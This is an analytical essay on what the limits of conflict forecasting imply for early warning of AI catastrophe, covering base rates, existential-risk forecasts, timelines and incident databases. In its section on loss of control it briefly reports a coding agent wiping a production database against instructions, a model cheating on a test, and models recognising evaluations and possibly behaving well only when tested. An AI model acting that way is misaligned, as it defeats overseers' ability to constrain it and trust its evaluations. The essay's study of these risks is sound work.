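# What the limits of conflict forecasting imply for early warning of AI catastrophe

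## What conflict forecasters learned and what AI early warning is asked to do

Early warning is information that a harm is becoming more likely, received early enough to act on. Scholars and governments have worked on early warning of war and political violence since the 1960s. Early warning for artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer and covers harms ranging from fraud and software failures to people losing control of an AI system altogether. The practical question is whether someone watching for an AI catastrophe can expect to know its date in advance, its probability, or only that the conditions for it have worsened. Conflict forecasters have long tried to answer the same question about war, and their many failures are more instructive than their successes.

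### How a conflict forecast works

A forecaster first picks a unit and an outcome to predict. The unit is usually one country in one month, though some systems divide the map into small grid cells. The outcome is either onset, meaning the start of violence where there was none shortly before, or the number of deaths. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) predicted onset. They counted any month with a battle-related death as conflict and excluded months in which fighting was already under way. Entrants to the contest described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) forecast the number of deaths as a distribution of possible values.

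Mueller and Rauh used more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, reduced the articles to 30 themes such as trade, terror and religion. The forecast used each theme's share of a country's coverage, along with three counts of the months since past violence of different sizes. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, used these inputs to estimate the risk for the following month.

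A model can fit past data closely and still be useless for forecasting, so forecasters test it on later data that they didn't use to build it. Mueller and Rauh trained their model on everything up to a given month, forecast the next month, and compared the forecast with what happened. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, month by month, from February 2005 to August 2020.

Their results show why a return to violence is much easier to predict than an outbreak in a peaceful country. Immediately after a conflict ends, the risk of a new outbreak in the next month is close to 40%. After two years it is about 0.5%, and after ten years about 0.2%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, so a forecaster who knows only when the last deaths occurred can do very well on average. Mueller and Rauh measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC),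 which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random month before an outbreak than to a random month before continued peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Across all countries, conflict history alone reached 0.92, and adding news text did not improve it.

In countries with no battle deaths for ten years, the same history model scored only 0.53, which is statistically no better than guessing. Its overall score of 0.92 did not show this failure. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting these cases the hard problem. News text did better on them than conflict history, which had worked well elsewhere, and reached 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.86). Mueller and Rauh also tried known causes of war, namely political institutions, conflicts in neighbouring countries, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities, but none consistently improved the forecast.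 *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) records the view at a European Commission workshop that machine learning still does poorly on new conflicts in previously peaceful societies.

### False alarms, missed events and misleading accuracy

The base rate of an event is how often it has occurred, per unit of time or per case. When the base rate is very low, accuracy is a poor measure of forecasting skill. At a base rate of 0.2%, a forecaster who predicts peace every month is right 99.8% of the time but never warns of a conflict.

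Suppose a model catches 80% of outbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of quiet months. Both figures are invented, and both would be respectable. In 10,000 country-months there are 20 outbreaks. The model catches 16 of them and raises 998 false alarms, so about one alarm in 63 is correct.

For this reason *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends judging forecasts of rare events by precision (the share of alarms that prove correct) and recall (the share of events that the model caught). The curve behind the AUC gives quiet cases the same weight as wars. A model can rank cases well and still raise a great many false alarms, and this concern applies to the 0.79 above. The paper seems to go too far, though, in claiming that a model which never predicts war would do well on the curve, since a model that assigns every country the same risk has an AUC of 0.5.

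The choice of score also affects which models people build. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) points out that a model tuned to minimise average error is unlikely to predict an onset, because onsets are rare and false alarms would be expected to add more error than correct predictions remove. In quiet zones, a forecast of zero scores best. The paper suggests using a separate score that heavily rewards correctly predicted onsets.

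Individual cases are harder to judge than the totals. Mueller and Rauh's model showed raised risk in Lesotho in 2014, during a political crisis with gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. The conflict database they used recorded no outbreak, so Lesotho counts as a false alarm, although the danger may well have been real. Belarus in August 2020 was a missed event, and so was Syria in 2011. MIT Technology Review reports that a 2011 study from the Peace Research Institute Oslo put the chance of violence in Syria below 0.05%, and the civil war began that March. One outcome rarely refutes a probability, but a miss at a probability that low is hard to attribute to bad luck.

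How many false alarms are too many depends on what a response costs. Mueller and Rauh work through an example in which a conflict does $100 billion of damage, an intervention costs $1 billion, and one intervention in four succeeds. Acting then pays whenever

risk × 0.25 × $100 billion > $1 billion,

that is, whenever the risk exceeds 4%. On their actual forecasts the cheapest cutoff was close to this, at 4.7%, and about one intervention in six would have preceded an outbreak. If only one intervention in twenty succeeds, the cutoff rises to about 20%. The dollar figures are assumptions. What carries over to other fields is that a warning which is usually wrong can still be worth heeding, provided that the response is cheap and works reasonably often.

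### Five limits

Five difficulties recur in this work, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

When events are rare, forecasters have few past cases to learn from. If a region has had three coups, and soldiers went unpaid before all three, a forecaster cannot easily tell whether the missed pay was a warning sign or a coincidence.

When an accident can trigger an event, forecasters may be able to judge whether the event is likely without knowing when it will happen. A structural condition is a slow-changing feature of a situation that makes an event possible or more likely, and a trigger is the particular act or accident that starts it. A fire service can measure how dry a forest is without knowing who will drop a cigarette. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) goes further, arguing that if states decide rationally whether to fight, what tips them into war is typically something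 that neither researchers nor the states themselves could observe beforehand, so the onset of any individual war is indeterminate even in theory. Such arguments count against point predictions (forecasts that a particular event will happen by a stated time, or single probabilities for it), but much less against estimates of the underlying condition. In Cameroon, for example, Mueller and Rauh's estimated risk was above their intervention threshold for a long time before violence broke out.

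Persistence is the tendency of next month to resemble this month. If 200 people died in a country's fighting in May, the persistence baseline is a forecast of 200 for June. It takes no skill and is often hard to improve on. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) find that models built only on recent outcomes match or outperform more complex ones across several countries. Such forecasts fail at turning points, when people most want a warning.

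When the sizes of events follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme events account for much or most of the total harm. The average death toll of ten wars is therefore a poor guide to the next war, which may kill more people than the previous ten combined.

A self-defeating warning prompts action that prevents what it predicted or makes it less likely. For example, an inspector reports that a dam is about to fail, engineers lower the water, the dam holds, and the inspector appears to have been wrong. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge this difficulty, and their cost estimates assume that neither the forecast nor the policymaker's presence changes how well the forecast performs. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, mentions that a public forecast may also reveal the threshold at which outsiders would intervene. A government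 or rebel group could presumably then stay just below it.

In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asks whether these limits come from deficient models, data and assumptions, in which case forecasting errors should shrink gradually, or whether some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) compare political violence with other hazards such as earthquakes, and try to dispel myths about prediction while crediting the field with substantial progress. More data should ease the problem of rarity for both earthquakes and wars, but it cannot remove the difficulty that governments and rebels, unlike geological faults, can change their behaviour in response to a forecast.

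### What AI early warning is about

War forecasters can at least count deaths, but people who want early warning about AI have not agreed on which outcome to forecast. The term "early warning" covers at least three different targets.

Everyday incidents are harms such as a self-driving car crash or a fraud that uses a faked video. They happen often enough to be counted, and in many of them the system does just what its user asked.

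Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot prevent, constrain or reverse the result. This is close to the definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, observe that this could already cover a model that cheats on a test, or a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* required that there be no clear path to regaining control, which left it uncertain whether cases where recovery was possible but very expensive would count.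 The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes them by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The database deletion is better described as a loss-of-control incident, a reported event in which an AI system acted against its instructions or limits, usually far short of full loss of control. A forecast that loss of control will occur next year is nearly certain to come true under the broadest definition but would be an extraordinary claim under the narrowest. Stix and colleagues worry that using the term loosely will lead to "crying wolf" and make real early signs harder to recognise. They propose three degrees: deviation, which is relatively easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained by people; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

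AI-driven instability is unrest, political violence or institutional breakdown in which the effects of AI are a substantial cause. It could happen even if AI systems did exactly what people wanted, for example if employers' use of AI led to mass unemployment. Of the three targets, it is the closest to what conflict forecasters already study, and models of political instability have existed for decades.

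Few authors have directly compared AI early warning with conflict forecasting. IST's report draws on a related field, the indications and warning methods used by intelligence agencies. Anyone making the wider comparison must build much of it from the two literatures. Two differences between the fields are immediately obvious.

AI catastrophe has no past cases. Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 onsets to work with, and even their hard cases included outbreaks on which they could test the model. For AI catastrophe, there is no base rate to measure and no later data to check a forecast against. Scenarios are a weak substitute. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Researchers imagined these scenarios, so the number of them is not evidence of how often such events would happen. Smaller incidents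 may come first and supply some of the missing evidence. The introduction to IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter interview with the people who wrote the IST report, applies Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "gradually, and then suddenly", to loss of control, and adds that it would probably not happen overnight. If so, there would be some time to observe it, though perhaps not much at the end.

The other difference is an advantage for AI early warning. Researchers can run an AI system thousands of times in the same situation, change a single instruction, and record how often it breaks a rule. Conflict forecasters have never had this kind of evidence about underlying conditions, because nobody can rerun Belarus in the summer of 2020 with one detail changed. The quality of the evidence depends on whether the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that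 models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every run.

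## Forecasts of the probability of AI catastrophe

Many people have put a probability on AI catastrophe despite the lack of past cases. The largest organised attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has since compared some of the participants' short-run forecasts with what happened, which provides some evidence of how reliable the long-run forecasts are.

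### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 89 were experts on the threats. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

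Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes in 2022, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. This method rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. It is meant to encourage them to work out the most defensible answer, since that should be the best guess at what other careful forecasters will say. However, it cannot expose a mistake that the whole group shares.

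According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives median forecasts for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less.

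Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were impartially weighing faint clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

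The medians may also not represent expert opinion. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. Commenters also pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Nobody tested whether the wording affected the tournament's participants, who were presumably more used to thinking about small probabilities.

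### What the short-run forecasts showed

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks for language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

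The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but this treats the outcomes as independent. All four reflect one surge in the ability of language models, so a fair figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

Even if one group were proved right about AI progress, most of the disagreement about risk would remain. After the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the gap concerns what powerful AI would do, which benchmark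 scores can't settle.

Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions also gave no guide to whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so their errors on AI did not come from a general tendency to underrate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This result is familiar in conflict forecasting, and it has the same cause here, since many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

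### What rarity does to the evidence

Three short calculations show why a record without catastrophes settles so little.

As in forecasts of war, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the event is rare. Suppose the danger is real in one case out of a hundred, and a warning system catches 80% of real dangers and clears 80% of harmless cases. In 10,000 cases, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the system would have to clear more than 99% of the harmless cases. A developer could demonstrate that with enough harmless cases, but demonstrating the 80% catch rate would require real catastrophes.

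An empty record also puts only a loose limit on the risk. If the yearly risk is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of four quiet years in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁴,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. Four event-free years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, are therefore compatible at the 95% level with any yearly risk up to about 53%. Hardly anyone believes that the risk was so high, but their reasons come from what the systems of those years could do and not from the record. It would take 298 quiet years to bring the limit down to 1%. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, too, and AI systems have changed so much since 2022 that the early years are poor evidence about the next one.

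The last calculation concerns the choice between forecasters. One puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 1%. Each quiet year favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so the number of quiet years needed to favour it by ten to one is

ln 10 ÷ ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254.

A single catastrophe would immediately favour the higher forecast by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning. The tournament's medians are harder still to tell apart. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, they come to yearly risks of about 0.04% and 0.005%. It would take some 6,700 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower one by ten to one.

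### Should such numbers inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind. But in their essay they describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count how often similar events happened in a set of past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

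A forecaster can also work from theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but they can use physics to estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. No comparable theory exists for AI, and the heavy tail of losses makes it risky to extrapolate from small incidents to large ones.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might accept from someone with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F, who always gives the true probability, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better under the logarithmic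 rule, a standard way of scoring probability forecasts.

The figure of a hundred million questions is so high largely because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the noise cancels out. The requirement then drops to roughly a hundred thousand questions, or about a thousand if all of them concern events with true probabilities below 1%. A forecaster who exaggerates small risks can therefore be detected in principle, given enough questions about unlikely events that resolve soon. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction, because someone who is well calibrated on a thousand small risks (so that events given 0.5% happen about one time in 200) may be badly wrong about a different kind of risk.

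They also argue on political grounds that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject. Extinction is so bad, they say, that even a guessed probability of 1% can seem to justify almost anything.

Molly Hickman's main point in reply is that nobody can avoid estimating. She had a stake in the question, since she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, had earlier been on FRI's staff, and co-wrote the tournament paper. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. She argues that a phrase such as "very unlikely" hides disagreements that would be visible in numbers. She adds that changes in a forecast over time are useful, and cites the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. It rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11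 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

The Ukraine example does not answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in geopolitics, where similar cases exist and questions resolve within months. One success picked out afterwards is also weak evidence. Hickman's argument about exposing disagreements is better, and an error in one of her own examples supports it. She imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. Readers can find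 the inconsistency only because she used numbers rather than words such as "negligible" and "concerning".

Inaccurate probabilities can still make an argument more rigorous, but whether they should guide policy depends partly on the policy. By the break-even rule used for conflict prevention, a measure that costs a ten-thousandth of the damage at stake, and works one time in four, pays off if the risk is above 0.04%. Both of the tournament's medians for AI are well above that, so the dispute between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. A measure that costs one two-hundredth of the damage, with the same chance of success, needs a risk of 2%, and only the experts' median is that high. The participants seem to have reasoned along these lines, since both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks.

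Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preferring policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, which works well for cheap measures. For expensive ones, they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high.

### Forecasting precursors

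Forecasters get no feedback on catastrophe itself, but they can predict events that might precede it and that resolve soon. Such forecasts can be compared using far less data. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of a set of independent events and another gives 30%, nine or ten questions that all resolve "no" would favour the first by about ten to one. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse forecasts of this sort but warn about how the events are defined. Metaculus once put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

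A more serious difficulty is that people can use precursors to settle a disagreement only if they expect different precursors. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted a finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If people expect the same next five years and disagree only about what comes later, they will learn little from those years about who is right.

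Conditional forecasts address this problem by estimating how much the risk would rise if a particular precursor occurred. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly probability at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

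Most of the panel did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The panel was wrong about the timing by at least five years, but its conditional estimate did not depend on the timing. Anyone who accepted that estimate could move from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as the test result came in, without a new survey. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%, and it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies adopted stronger safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A government could not have worked out which step to take from a single unconditional probability.

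Later evidence complicates this success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the second group to finish the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

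Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a written test and then overestimated its effect in a laboratory. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that the written test was a poor measure of the danger from novices using AI, at least in 2025. The test might still be relevant to people who already have laboratory skills.

Parry and colleagues collected their survey's first forecasts after o3 had passed the virology threshold, but the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the conditional estimate of 1.5%. It fell to 0.2% once the forecasters had seen the trial's results. The panel was different and the definition of an outbreak slightly broader, so the gap does not prove that anyone went back on an earlier estimate. It suggests, though, that people do not always stick to their conditional estimates, and that a threshold agreed in advance may seem less important by the time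 a model crosses it. A government that wants to use such thresholds would benefit from surveying the same panel again soon after a model crosses each one.

### Forecasting dates

Some forecasters predict a date instead of a probability. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

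Their dates have since moved both later and earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* nevertheless moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change and somewhat more confidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

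Less than three months later, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They meant AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could hire the best in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

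The main cause was one estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They treat the miss as a fault in the model, which seems right.

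But METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's 80% share is read proportionally, which reproduces the 1.7, the lower end of that range implies a speed-up of only about 1.2. The new dates also vary with the method, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods extend the same recent trends, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

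A planner who had relied on the August dates would have had to start again in November. The model's forecast of how much AI currently speeds up AI research was more useful, because a measurement could contradict it within three months. That speed-up already exists, and it would be worth tracking even if every date proved wrong. None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe. Such a forecast would need further assumptions about whether developers can control a superhuman AI researcher, and the evidence on those is as weak as before.

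### Can AI forecasters help?

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, although its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest, but it rightly points out that the Metaculus contests include only short-term questions.

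That point matters more for AI catastrophe than who is ahead. A bot's forecasts, like a person's, earn trust by being right about things that have happened. If short-run accuracy among the tournament's participants didn't show whose extinction forecasts to believe, an equally accurate bot's forecast deserves no more trust than theirs. Its inputs probably also include the published human estimates, in which case its agreement with them would not be independent support.

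Bots could help by answering more questions than people will. It takes about a thousand questions about events with probabilities below 1% to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability that low, and few people would answer that many. A bot can do so cheaply, and can update its forecasts of hundreds of precursors every day. Researchers can also ask it the same question many times, in percentages and in odds, to see whether its answers shift with the wording as the public's did. A bot that passed all these checks would be consistent and well calibrated on small risks, but researchers would still have no outcome against which to check its probability of extinction.

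## What incident records measure in self-driving cars and deepfakes

Smaller AI harms, unlike catastrophes, are common, and public databases collect news of them. If these records showed which harms were growing, they could give early warning without anyone guessing a probability. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on self-driving cars and deepfakes (faked video, images or audio) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They borrowed their approach from epidemiologists, who also work with late and incomplete reports.

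Their source was the AI Incident Database. Volunteers send it news articles, and human editors group the articles into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor in which language models sort news stories automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Double counting probably explains part of the gap, because the OECD monitor groups stories in four-day windows and can record one long-running story as several incidents.

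### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported.

The first of these is exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred. Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, it does harm once in 10,000 uses, and one harm in ten reaches a database. That makes 100 harms and 10 reports. If people use it four million times the next year and it does harm once in 20,000 uses, that makes 200 harms and 20 reports. Reports have doubled, although each use is half as risky.

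In the United States, companies must report certain self-driving car crashes to the national road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. They pieced the mileage together from industry figures, but the rate fell unless those figures overstate the growth in mileage by a factor of about 1.7 or more. The number of crashes still nearly doubled, which matters to anyone planning for next year's injuries.

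The share of harms reported is the hardest of the three to measure. A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and discloses it, and if the database's editors then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If half of the remaining cases pass each of these six steps, one in 64 harms enters the database. If 56% passed each step instead, the count would roughly double with no change in the number of harms.

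The steps also favour some harms over others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to be recorded, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises poor neighbourhoods is not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, notes that news-based records overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It drew its largest block of records from one research site, and it does not treat any of its counts as an estimate of how often agents fail.

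### From reports to phases

Abraham and colleagues try to remove these distortions one at a time, starting with reporting delay. They estimate from past incidents how long reports take to arrive, then scale up the counts for the most recent months to allow for reports still to come. For example, if half of a month's incidents usually appear straight away, they would double the latest count.

Next they adjust for exposure, using miles driven for cars and a substitute measure for deepfakes. They also adjust the deepfake series for media attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". They don't adjust the car series for media attention because they judge that bursts of publicity after crashes are too short to matter.

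The last step assigns the harm to one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents persist at a high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results.
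6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents few and minor.

Each phase is meant to call for a different response, from watching for further cases to audits and enforcement. Simple rules assign the phase based on how far the risk is above or below its long-run average and whether it has been rising over three months. The rules are ambiguous in the case that matters most for early warning, because a risk that is low but rising meets the published criteria for both rare occurrence and rapid expansion.

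### Self-driving cars

The database held 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025. 57% of the months had no incidents, and no month had more than four. On average, 170 days passed between an incident and its report.

California is an unusually good place to check these figures, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. If the news-based record were a good guide to risk, it should rise and fall roughly with the collision reports.

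It barely did. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to no more than 0.20, which is not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also applied the phase rules to each series separately. The phases matched in 15% of 85 months, or 13 months, when chance alone would produce about eight matches. (The dates they give for this comparison span only 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

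The two series could not have matched in 46 of those months, because the database had no incidents and the California series never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months, they matched only a third of the time.

News records can be misleading, as they were after a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The company suspended its operations, and its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, however, average risk rose slightly over the following six months, which the paper attributes to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the database would have seen no sign that many of the cars had stopped operating.

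Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles driven in California for each of the four years with data. The rate fell slightly, and they suggest that the number of incidents is explained by an increase in driving rather than in danger. Their evidence is weak, because the trend could easily be chance and some of the incidents happened outside California. The national crash figures are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

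### Deepfakes

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, the paper uses stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects they like. It adds up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of older ones every 24 months. The total measures programmers' interest in free deepfake software. It misses commercial services, and it doesn't show whether someone tried a tool once or uses it every day for fraud.

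The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To find out when risk changed, Abraham and colleagues first estimated how many incidents to expect each month:

log(expected incidents) = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² + *d* × media attention + log(exposure),

where *t* is time. They then searched for dates at which actual incidents shifted relative to this expectation. They found a lasting jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and concluded that deepfakes had become endemic and unmitigated.

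There are several reasons to doubt that the jump could have given a year's notice. The algorithm found it using data up to 2025. During 2022 the database recorded fewer than one deepfake incident a month, too few for anyone to have recognised a lasting change at the time. In the paper's robustness checks, the date of the jump ranges from September 2021 to January 2023. The main text links the jump to the release of tools including Roop, but an appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023.

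The formula is also poorly suited to early warning. It includes terms for time, so any smooth acceleration in incidents counts as expected, and a harm that grew steadily worse could show no excess risk.

The phase also depends on the analyst's choices. The "unmitigated" label comes from a simplified three-phase scheme, and under the original six-phase rules the same months count as endemic and mitigated. When the paper divides the series more finely, February to September 2025 becomes "rare and mitigated" because GitHub stars had grown faster than incidents, even though those months averaged 13.2 incidents, the most in the whole series.

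The paper's claim that early action by platforms worked is no better supported. It rests on a drop in measured risk between the three months before TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 and the three months after. At the time, the database was recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months.

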